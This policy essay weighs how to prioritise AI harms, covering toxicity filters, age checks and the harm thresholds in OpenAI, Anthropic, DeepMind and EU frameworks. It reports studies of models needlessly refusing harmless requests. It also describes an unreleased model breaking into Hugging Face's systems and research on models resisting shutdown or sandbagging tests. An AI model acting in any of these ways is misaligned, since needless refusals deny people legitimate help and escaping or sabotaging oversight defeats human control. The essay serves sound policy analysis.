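A defender of cost-effectiveness can reply that the developer should first pay to fix its own product, and use cost-effectiveness only to decide how to spend money it doesn't already owe. Making developers pay may also be a cheap way to prevent harm, because it gives them a reason to be careful. This reply is good when the developer is known and solvent. But if the developer has gone bankrupt, or nobody can tell whose model made a picture, the victims have to rely on people who have no special obligation to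 them.

Harm to some people is expensive to prevent. Suppose a million dollars would correct dangerous medical answers for 50,000 people who use a chatbot in English, or for 500 who use it in a minority language. A funder who chooses by the number of people helped will fund the English work this year, and may do so every year. Orwat and colleagues make a related objection to the EU's risk tiers, which they think protect people unequally.

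The reply is that helping the 500 would leave 50,000 others in the same danger, each with just as strong a claim. That seems decisive for a charity. But a state has duties to all its residents, so it has good reason to set a minimum standard of safety in every language and to use cost-effectiveness only above that minimum. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off would not secure that minimum here unless each of them counted as much as 100 others.

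Structural harms, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, are the hardest to fit into the calculation. Nobody can measure what share of the problem a million dollars would remove, so an analyst may leave the estimate blank, which in practice counts as zero. One expert on the panel called the concentration of power "stubbornly persistent", because the organisations that develop AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits.

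When it is unclear how much of a harm funding would prevent, 80,000 Hours would enter a guess, and would score a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. A guess is better than a blank, which amounts to an estimate of zero and is probably less accurate. But if the harm is 100,000 units and plausible guesses for the share a million dollars would prevent run from 0.001% to 1%, the money prevents somewhere between one unit and 1,000. A funder could reasonably reserve part of its budget for harms this uncertain and choose the projects with the most convincing explanations of how they would reduce the harm.

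### Safeguards that cause harm

The calculation should also subtract any harm a safeguard does. Toxicity filters, for example, remove abusive text from websites and from models' training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the early evidence that these filters also penalise minorities. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found that a popular scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

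The problem persists in newer filters. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for selecting training text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. They also examined C4, a large collection of web pages filtered with a list of banned words. By their count, the list removed about 37% of the documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language, but less than 8% of all documents.

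The 37% is uncertain, because many of the documents with that label were lists of search terms or artists' names. The list also removed many offensive or stereotyping texts, as intended, so dropping it would bring back some of the harm it prevents. Deas and colleagues did not test how the filters affect finished models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence of a similar bias later in training, where the models that score a chatbot's answers often give higher scores to mainstream English.

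Refusals can do harm by withholding useful help. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The results varied widely, as four of the models show.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
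| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across the 21 models, there was almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. This suggests that models don't need to refuse harmless requests to be safe. In one needless refusal, Llama-3-8B would not respond to a user who had written that they were proud to be Jewish. The models were mostly small and older, and other AI models judged their answers. The judges agreed well about needless refusals but much less about harmful compliance, so the figures for needless refusals are more reliable.

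*Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) found that 18 model configurations refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused even when the request raised no separate safety concern. Some caution is defensible, since a user may be wrong that a rule is unjust. But the models discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, so many of the refusals did not result from a failure to notice the problem.

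Developers can reduce unnecessary refusals and make other refusals more useful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that safety training teaches models to react to harmless words that happen to appear in harmful examples. It reports that training that accounts for those words gives a better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals while keeping strong safeguards against harmful content. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), prompting models to explain their refusals and direct users to better alternatives improved refusal quality by 28.1%.

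Age checks protect children but reduce everyone's privacy. New laws are extending them to AI, as McConvey (2026) reports in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. According to the literature review *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), proof of age often means collecting identifiable data from all users. Kolas (2026) warns in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that the resulting stores of passports and selfies attract hackers.

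Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, add that the checks can exclude adults. They cite an estimate that 11% of American adults have no driving licence or similar photo ID. Children can get around the checks by borrowing an adult's account or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their device appear to be in another country.

### The proportionality test

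Courts use the proportionality test for conflicts like this one. Orwat and colleagues trace it to Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A restriction of a right must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and must leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be suitable (it helps to achieve the aim), necessary (no less intrusive measure would work as well) and balanced (the loss is not out of proportion to the gain).

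Suppose a law required every chatbot user to prove their age with an identity document. Protecting children from sexual content and encouragement to self-harm is a legitimate aim. The law would probably be suitable for this aim even though some children would evade it, because a measure can help without working every time.

Necessity is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a less intrusive method, in which software predicts which accounts belong to people under 18 and may move them to a version for teenagers. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age to lift the restrictions. Lueks and colleagues accept predictions that a service makes for itself, because these need not create new privacy risks.

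Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users and ten million adult ones, and the software identifies 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. At most 500,000 adults then have to show a document, instead of ten million. If 10% of teenagers would evade a document check, both methods protect 900,000 teenagers, and the law fails the test of necessity. If only 2% would evade it, the law protects 80,000 more teenagers, so the court has to consider balance. The law would make about 119 more adults show a document for each additional teenager it protects. That seems too many for a chatbot that mainly helps with homework, but it might be acceptable for one designed for sexual conversation.

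Lueks and colleagues would start with parental controls on the child's own device, followed by age checks that keep the data on the device, and then digital wallets that prove someone's age without revealing anything else. They argue that people can get round both intrusive and unintrusive systems, so it is better to accept slightly less reliability for much less intrusion. However, checks on the device would give Google and Apple more power. Parental controls are also not enough where criminal law forbids giving certain content to minors, because the provider cannot tell whether anyone has checked the user's age.

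OpenAI's *Teen safety freedom and privacy* states that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and that it considers asking for ID a worthwhile "privacy compromise for adults". The proportionality test is more demanding, because the company would also have to show that no less intrusive measure would work. But in the test's last step, someone still has to decide how much loss of privacy is justified to protect a child.

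### Do forgone benefits count as much as harms?

The balance must also include the benefits people lose because of a safeguard. Suppose a chatbot's answers about medicines cause ten bleeds a year and prevent 30. Blocking all such questions would prevent the ten but allow the 30, so if every bleed counts the same, the company should let the chatbot keep answering. The case for counting them equally is that a bleed is just as dangerous to a patient who got no warning as to one who got a wrong answer.

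Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to help. They would condemn someone who poisoned a well far more than someone who did not pay to dig one, even if the same number of people died. One reason is that if failing to help were just as bad, people would be to blame for every death they could have prevented, and avoiding that blame would take up most of their lives. Another is that the ten patients can complain about what the company did to them, while the 30 may have had no right to its advice.

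This view does not settle the matter until someone specifies how much worse it is to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. The company should block the questions only if causing a bleed is more than three times as bad as failing to prevent one. If the chatbot prevented only 12 bleeds, causing one would need to be just over 1.2 times as bad to justify blocking the questions.

The distinction between causing harm and failing to help also depends on who is acting. A company that has never offered medical answers only fails to help. One that suddenly withdraws answers that patients rely on comes closer to causing harm. A regulator that bans these answers stops other people from helping, and if it allows them, any wrong advice comes from someone else. Regulators therefore have the weakest reason to give forgone benefits less weight than harms.

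Claims about benefits need the same scrutiny as claims about harms, especially when they come from a company that profits from the product. If 25 of the 30 patients would have asked a pharmacist instead and got the right answer, blocking the questions leads to only five bleeds, and the company should block them even if every bleed counts the same.

Blocking the questions is also rarely the only safeguard. If connecting the chatbot to a reliable list of drug interactions would prevent eight of the ten bleeds, and the company could still prevent the other 30, connecting it would be better than blocking the questions unless causing a bleed is more than 15 times as bad as failing to prevent one.

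## How developers and the EU drew up their short lists

The leading AI developers set a few conditions, shortlist the harms that meet them, and reserve their strictest safeguards for those, rather than working through all of these steps for every harm in a catalogue. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted by experts, also has a short list.

Selecting harms by a threshold can give a very different result from ranking them by expected deaths. In an invented example, wrong medical advice kills 900 people a year, one at a time, while an AI-assisted attack that would kill 5,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, which is five expected deaths a year. A company that tracks only events that could kill thousands would track the attack and leave out the medical advice.

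### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2023, has the most explicit conditions. It is the company's policy for its models' most dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model can do or help someone do. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category" if the risk it creates passes all five of these tests.

| Test | What has to be true |
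|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how frontier AI (the most capable models) would lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of a model can closely track its potential to cause that harm |
| Severe | Thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the economy could lose hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (for example, those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker |
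| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists |

Three capabilities passed: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the research that produces better models. OpenAI set two thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it significantly strengthens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a known weapon is High, and one that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon is Critical.

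None of the five tests measures how likely the harm is. A danger with a one in 100 chance and one with a one in a million chance can both count as plausible. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. But by then the tests have already excluded the medical advice in the example, so nobody compares its 900 expected deaths with the five expected from the attack.

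The fixed 2021 baseline keeps small increases in marginal risk from adding up unnoticed. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

### How high the severity bar is

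OpenAI now has two severity thresholds, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its duties under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code. It defines systemic risk to include any foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

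Each threshold gives a number of deaths and a sum of money, which implies an exchange rate between the two. The expert survey's threshold for catastrophe does the same.

| Bar | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own policy (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| OpenAI's legal document (2026) | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
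| Catastrophe in the expert survey | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion or more | $100,000 |

The legal document comes closest to the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death. By that measure, OpenAI's policy sets its financial threshold too high relative to its threshold for deaths. A cyberattack that cost $90 billion would fall below the financial threshold, although that loss is equivalent to about 6,300 deaths at the official rate. An attack that killed 2,000 people would meet the threshold for deaths, although those deaths are equivalent to only about $28 billion.

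OpenAI's two documents also set very different thresholds for harm. An AI-assisted attack on hospital computers that killed 200 people would be far above the legal threshold but far below the company's own.

### Four harms put through the tests

OpenAI has explained why it tracks biological weapons, but it has not published a result for each test on the other three harms in this table. The results shown for those three are an interpretation of OpenAI's criteria. The first column excludes how large the harm would be, because the severity test covers that.

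| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with bioweapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Depends on "grave injury" | Probably | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not |
| Slow loss of public trust | Yes | No | Possibly | Doubtful | Possibly |

Help with bioweapons meets the criteria most easily. States made biological weapons long before AI, but novelty here depends on who the attacker is, and a novice would have struggled to make one in 2021. Measurement is the criterion it meets least well. OpenAI tests models on five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, but a model's answers are only a rough guide to whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, so the company can add slower checks, such as laboratory studies and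 reviews by outside experts.

Sexual deepfakes come close to meeting OpenAI's criteria. A developer can easily test whether its model will make them, and victims can rarely get every copy removed. People could already fake such pictures in 2021, but doing so took more money and skill. The obstacle is severity, which depends on what "grave injury" means, and OpenAI does not define it. Deepfakes fail if the term covers only bodily injury, but a tool with 5,000 badly affected victims would pass if it also covers lasting psychological harm. The narrow reading needs an argument, because it would be odd to include a broken spine but exclude a breakdown that stops someone from working for years.

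Discrimination can pass the severity test through financial losses. In an invented example, a biased model screens applicants for thousands of employers, and 20 million people each lose $10,000 in pay as a result, for a total of $200 billion. But recruiters discriminated long before 2021, and courts can order employers to pay compensation. The best argument for calling the harm new is that a single model could reject the same people everywhere, whereas an applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter could try another firm.

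A slow loss of public trust fails OpenAI's tests mainly because nobody can measure it in advance. No evaluation before release would show how much a model will weaken confidence in courts or news over ten years. The loss could still be irremediable, and it could contribute to the kind of accumulative catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes. OpenAI's tests would miss most catastrophes of that kind, because each contribution is small and its effects depend on what other people and systems do.

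OpenAI seems to have applied the severity test more generously to AI self-improvement. Faster research would not kill anyone directly, but OpenAI worries that dangerous abilities would then appear faster than the company could detect and control them, with consequences it calls hard to predict. That worry is reasonable, but someone who accepts it cannot dismiss the loss of public trust merely because that harm would also come indirectly, through later events.

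Most of the excluded harms fail the severity bar because they reach people a few at a time. OpenAI's definition sets no time limit, so 900 deaths a year could in principle qualify by adding up to thousands within three years. But nearly all the scenarios in the policy are attacks or sudden accelerations, so OpenAI evidently has large events in mind.

OpenAI may have to withhold a model that crosses a threshold, or even stop developing it. The best defence of the bar is that if every common harm could have that effect, the company would either release nothing or stop taking the thresholds seriously. OpenAI adds that it deals with lesser harms through other rules, and that a high bar ensures the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is a good reason to have a special procedure for disasters, but it does not show that the other rules get enough staff and money, and the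 policy contains no figures from which an outsider could judge.

### Why persuasion and nuclear risk left the main list

The 2023 version of the policy also tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where AI-made content came from. It also concluded that the risks did not fit its criteria, given how it defines severe harm. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI handles persuasion through other measures, including investigations of influence operations and restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

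*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, accepts that society must do part of the work but argues that OpenAI must still do its own. This objection is strong for the most extreme level. Labels on AI-made pictures would do little against a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and the developer is best placed to detect such an ability before release. Such a model could also plausibly cause thousands of deaths, for instance by persuading people to refuse treatment during an epidemic. OpenAI's reasons are stronger for ordinary propaganda, which people already produced in large amounts before 2021. OpenAI could have dropped the lower levels and kept the highest.

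OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier, called "research categories". It develops threat models and better tests for these categories but sets no High or Critical threshold. The other research categories include a model's ability to work for long periods without direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to deliberately underperform in tests.

The move reflects the difficulty of measuring nuclear risks rather than their severity. OpenAI puts them first within this research because it considers them likely to be of "substantially greater severity", apparently than radiological weapons such as dirty bombs. A nuclear explosion would also easily clear the bar of thousands of casualties. But much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The company also mentions physical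 barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

The physical barriers are a good reason to give nuclear risk less priority, because they make it less likely that a chatbot's help would lead to a bomb. Secrecy is a poor reason, because it makes the risk harder to measure but no smaller. OpenAI partly compensates for this by building safeguards against requests for help with such weapons and planning to consult US government agencies.

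The legal document of 2026 brings both risks back, at least by name, but a regulator can put a risk on a company's list without getting a usable test for it. The document lists harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks and includes nuclear weapons in another. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it, because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The higher levels for weapons describe only biological and chemical threats.

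### What the rewrite has changed so far

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds that the company had imagined in a document written mostly in 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

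OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's immediate changes. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now isolates code written by models more strictly and requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. Automatic monitors check its stronger models when they use tools during training and testing, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as those models use.

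Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any policy built on capability thresholds is vulnerable to this mistake, because the safeguards come too late if the developer underestimates the model.

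All of these changes concern how OpenAI guards against dangers it already tracked. In its August statement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the policy to cover training as well as release, and did not mention tracking any new harm. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for the new practices as work in progress.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the same three tracked categories as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its results, in which both new models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, and Astra is also High for self-improvement. Persuasion, discrimination and sexual deepfakes remain outside the thresholds.

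Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified matching safeguards. OpenAI released both models with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The policy allows this if those safeguards are good enough, which OpenAI judges for itself. Putting a harm on the list therefore leads to much more security and monitoring, but it does not necessarily keep a model off the market.

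### Anthropic's factors and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Anthropic's harm framework of April 2025 is much broader, covering five kinds of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and effects on individual autonomy. For each, Anthropic looks at factors such as likelihood, scale, the people affected, duration, causality, how much the technology contributes, and how feasible it is to reduce the harm. All four harms in the table above would fit at least one of these kinds. Sexual deepfakes, for example, affect both mental health and autonomy.

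Anthropic used the framework to identify harms and design safeguards when it gave its models the ability to operate a computer. Its staff considered which software a model might use, and were particularly concerned about fraud through banking programs and phishing through messaging tools. They responded by setting stricter thresholds for enforcement and summarising users' activity in a way that can reveal misuse while protecting privacy.

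Anthropic's framework is much less useful for showing which harm comes first, because Anthropic has published no weights. Two analysts could follow it, agree on every score and still rank the harms differently. In an invented example, both give sexual deepfakes 2 out of 5 for scale and 5 for duration, give phishing 5 for scale and 2 for duration, and score the two harms equally on everything else. If one analyst counts duration double, deepfakes lead by 12 points to 9 on these two criteria. If the other counts scale double, phishing leads by the same margin.

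Anthropic has a separate policy for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. When Anthropic published the harm framework, the policy's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research. The third version of the policy, issued in February 2026, still deals with catastrophic risks. For other harms, Anthropic chooses proportionate safeguards based on the type and severity of the harm.

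The boundary between the two documents therefore excludes most harms from Anthropic's strictest rules. The argument for this boundary is that a company can correct a filter that misses phishing messages but may get no second chance after a pandemic, so only the pandemic risk needs a rule fixed beforehand. That justifies treating the two groups of harms differently, but not keeping the weights for common harms private. Anthropic could publish a range for each weight and still change it later.

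Google DeepMind also uses thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and discusses models that might undermine human control. It also added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it could be used to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale.

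This suggests that persuasion can suit a policy based on thresholds. Google DeepMind's level is harder to test for than knowledge of a pathogen, because researchers cannot ethically try to manipulate people into doing something seriously harmful. But they can measure smaller changes in volunteers' beliefs or behaviour and treat these as a warning. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a research category on the same basis.

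Sexual deepfakes and discrimination are also missing from Google DeepMind's list, mainly because it starts from powerful capabilities. A model needs no unusual ability to draw a sexual picture or to favour white applicants. The argument for starting from capabilities is that a developer can test them before release, and that a new level of capability is what distinguishes its latest model from those already available. This makes sense for a policy about when to release a model, but the policy is not a list of the worst things that Google's products do.

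### How discrimination left the EU's required list

OpenAI acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing such risks. The EU's list has a legal basis in the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups.

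The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, required every provider to assess only four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that providers could consider, and removed the separate heading for automated AI research. The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the same four required risks.

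The drafters justified the short list with the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Large-scale discrimination clearly meets the last two conditions but may not meet the first, because a small, old model can also reject applicants unfairly. The drafters also pointed to international work on AI safety, which had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and control.

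Weaker models can write propaganda too, so a strict reading of "specific" would also exclude manipulation. A more plausible reading is that the danger should grow as models become more capable. Manipulation then qualifies, because a better model is probably more persuasive. It is less clear whether discrimination qualifies. A more capable model is not necessarily more biased, but employers will trust it with more decisions, so the same bias can affect more people.

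The critics' best argument comes from the Act itself. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) lists risks that international approaches had already identified, including harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and threats to privacy, alongside chemical weapons and offensive cyber capabilities. Recitals do not create duties, but this one is good evidence of what the legislators meant by systemic risk.

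Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act made a related complaint in a letter to the Commission in March 2025. They objected that the code was narrowing a law agreed by elected legislators, because it made it largely voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Among civil society groups, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe criticised the code for treating fundamental rights as optional, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the text neglected the public's access to reliable information.

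The final text partly addressed these critics' concerns. Besides the four named risks, a provider must run a structured process to identify other systemic risks, covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Every provider must assess cyber offence, but it has to assess and reduce the risk of discrimination only if its own process identifies that risk as systemic.

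OpenAI's legal document describes a broad process for identifying risks, drawing on the company's own research, outside experts and government agencies, and then lists exactly the four risks that the Code names. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have considered other risks, such as discrimination, and decided that they were not systemic. But a reader cannot find out whether it did, or why.

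In December 2026 the four named risks are still the ones that every signatory must assess. Since August 2026 the Act has let the Commission enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, including by fines, so it can now ask a company to justify leaving a risk out. Whether the open-ended duty adds anything to the short list depends largely on whether the Commission uses these powers on risks the Code doesn't name.

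The narrow reading of "specific" excludes more from the EU's list than any other choice. The best argument for this reading is that other laws already deal with much of what it excludes. EU law has long prohibited discrimination in employment, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. A code for a handful of model developers can then concentrate on dangers that no other law covers.

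This defence is persuasive for a program built to screen job applications, once the high-risk rules apply to it, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027. The rules are also poorly suited to bias that comes from the underlying model. Suppose 500 small firms build hiring tools on the same general-purpose model, which marks down applicants with foreign names. Each firm would have to find and correct the bias separately, often without access to the training data. The model's developer could correct it once for all of them, but the Code requires the developer to look for the problem only if it has already decided that the risk might be systemic.

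## Who should choose the principles, and what to do when they conflict

Under the EU's Code, the model's developer decides whether bias in hiring might be a systemic risk, and job applicants with foreign names have no say. Experts, elected bodies, the general public and the people most exposed to a harm also have some claim to make such decisions.

### What each group can claim

Experts are best placed to estimate how likely a harm is. A virologist knows more than a voter about whether a chatbot's advice would help someone grow a pathogen, but has no special knowledge of whether one death outweighs a thousand small losses. The choice of experts also matters. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Among experts at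 universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

Developers know their systems best and can change them quickly, but they also profit from them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People have less reason to accept a ranking of harms from leaders they distrust and cannot vote out, though this distrust doesn't show that the leaders would choose badly.

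An elected body has a claim to choose the principles because voters can remove it and its laws bind companies that would rather ignore them. That claim is weaker when a harm crosses borders, or when a majority cares little about a small group. According to the Social Science Research Council, forums on AI governance have so far left out much of the world.

The people most exposed to a harm know best what it is like. A woman whose colleagues are sharing a faked picture of her can describe losses that a severity scale omits. However, she has no special insight into how bad it is to lose a benefit payment, and nobody knows beforehand whom a pandemic would kill. Saeri and colleagues describe a moral hazard, because the people best placed to reduce the risks of AI are often not those who would suffer from them. This is a strong reason not to let developers make the final decision.

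A sensible division of labour is for experts to estimate how likely the harms are, for people exposed to the harms to help judge how severe they are, and for an elected body to decide how much each kind of loss counts. These roles can't be fully separated, because deciding how much evidence is enough is partly a value judgement.

### The decisions that the AI Act leaves to companies

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, providers of systems covered by the high-risk rules largely decide for themselves how much remaining risk is "acceptable". For example, a firm selling such a system to screen job applicants must manage the risks to applicants' rights, but it largely decides how often the software may wrongly reject people from a minority. The firm must tell the employer about the remaining risk, but the employer may not understand the warning, and the applicants may never hear of it. In some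 cases, a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, so the high-risk rules don't apply.

Orwat and colleagues object that courts and legislatures normally make such decisions. A court asks whether restricting a right serves another right or the public interest, whereas a company weighs the right against its own profits. Companies also differ in how much risk they tolerate, so some will protect the same right more than others.

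The firm can follow an official standard instead of deciding alone. But nobody elects the standards bodies, courts have little oversight of them, and groups with more money find it easier to take part. The bodies also have little experience interpreting fundamental rights. When it proposed the Act, the European Commission acknowledged that technical standards might not fully comply with EU law on matters such as discrimination.

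Orwat and colleagues want democratic bodies to identify these decisions as value judgements and make them in public, before companies apply them. They prefer legislation to court rulings because a court can act only when somebody sues, and it may take years for enough cases to settle the law.

The usual reply is that legislatures are too slow and know too little. One expert interviewed by Pew Research Center thought that the politicians at congressional hearings on AI "don't understand it at all". The report of a 2025 citizens' assembly, published by the Swiss university EPFL, warns that AI may be developing too fast for politics. Even so, the assembly's members called on political authorities to act without delay, and did not conclude that someone else should decide.

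This reply is a good reason not to ask a parliament to design a test for bias, but a weak reason not to ask it how much bias is tolerable. A parliament could rule, for example, that software may wrongly reject one group at most 10% more often than another. A technical agency could choose the test, and the parliament could review the limit every year without needing to change it for each new model. The Act already lets the Commission write "common specifications" where official standards are missing or inadequate. Using that power would at least move the choice to a public body, although voters do not elect the Commission directly.

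### How the public ranks the harms

Most surveys ask people how much each harm worries them, without making them choose between harms. Between August and October 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts about the same worries. The table shows how many were extremely or very concerned.

| Worry | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
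| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The two groups agree about bias and nearly agree about false information, but they differ widely about jobs. People could be very concerned about all four harms, so the figures do not show which one they would deal with first.

Pew's experts had written or presented work for AI conferences. The 272 experts in the severity survey specialised in AI risk, and they rated inequality and unemployment among the most likely causes of catastrophe even with mitigations. People who build or study AI may therefore disagree about jobs with specialists in AI risk, although the two surveys' questions differed too much to be sure.

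Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), which argues for enforceable rules on AI, surveyed 2,010 Australians. Their top concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The specialists' top three were weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and large-scale disinformation. This gap may be partly due to the options offered, since "criminal misuse" could include a cyberattack.

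When Quinnipiac made Americans choose the greater concern, 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing so. This result fits the specialists' greatest concern, weapons and cyberattacks, but it is a very coarse ranking.

Ordinary people care about more than familiar harms. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* cites a comparison in which US voters rated risks to society as a whole as both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

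Questions about trade-offs reveal more about people's values. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 80% of whom would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. The questions included the probabilities, so the answers depend less on what people believe about AI and more on what they think is worth risking. Noetel also helped to lead the study of 272 experts, but those experts were asked for probabilities, not trade-offs, so nobody can tell whether they would have answered these questions differently.

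*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) uses another good design. Academic experts and the public rated the same 71 scenarios, judging separately how likely, how risky, how beneficial and how good or bad each one was. If two groups agree on how likely job losses are but disagree on how bad they would be, more evidence about likelihood won't settle the dispute.

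Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes the closest thing to a full public ranking. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe, and could add their own concerns. OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience" for the results. Participants worried about misuse, and the organisers' report, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, also recommended tests for overreliance on AI. The experts' severity scale largely left out the effects of overreliance, so consulting the public can correct an omission by specialists.

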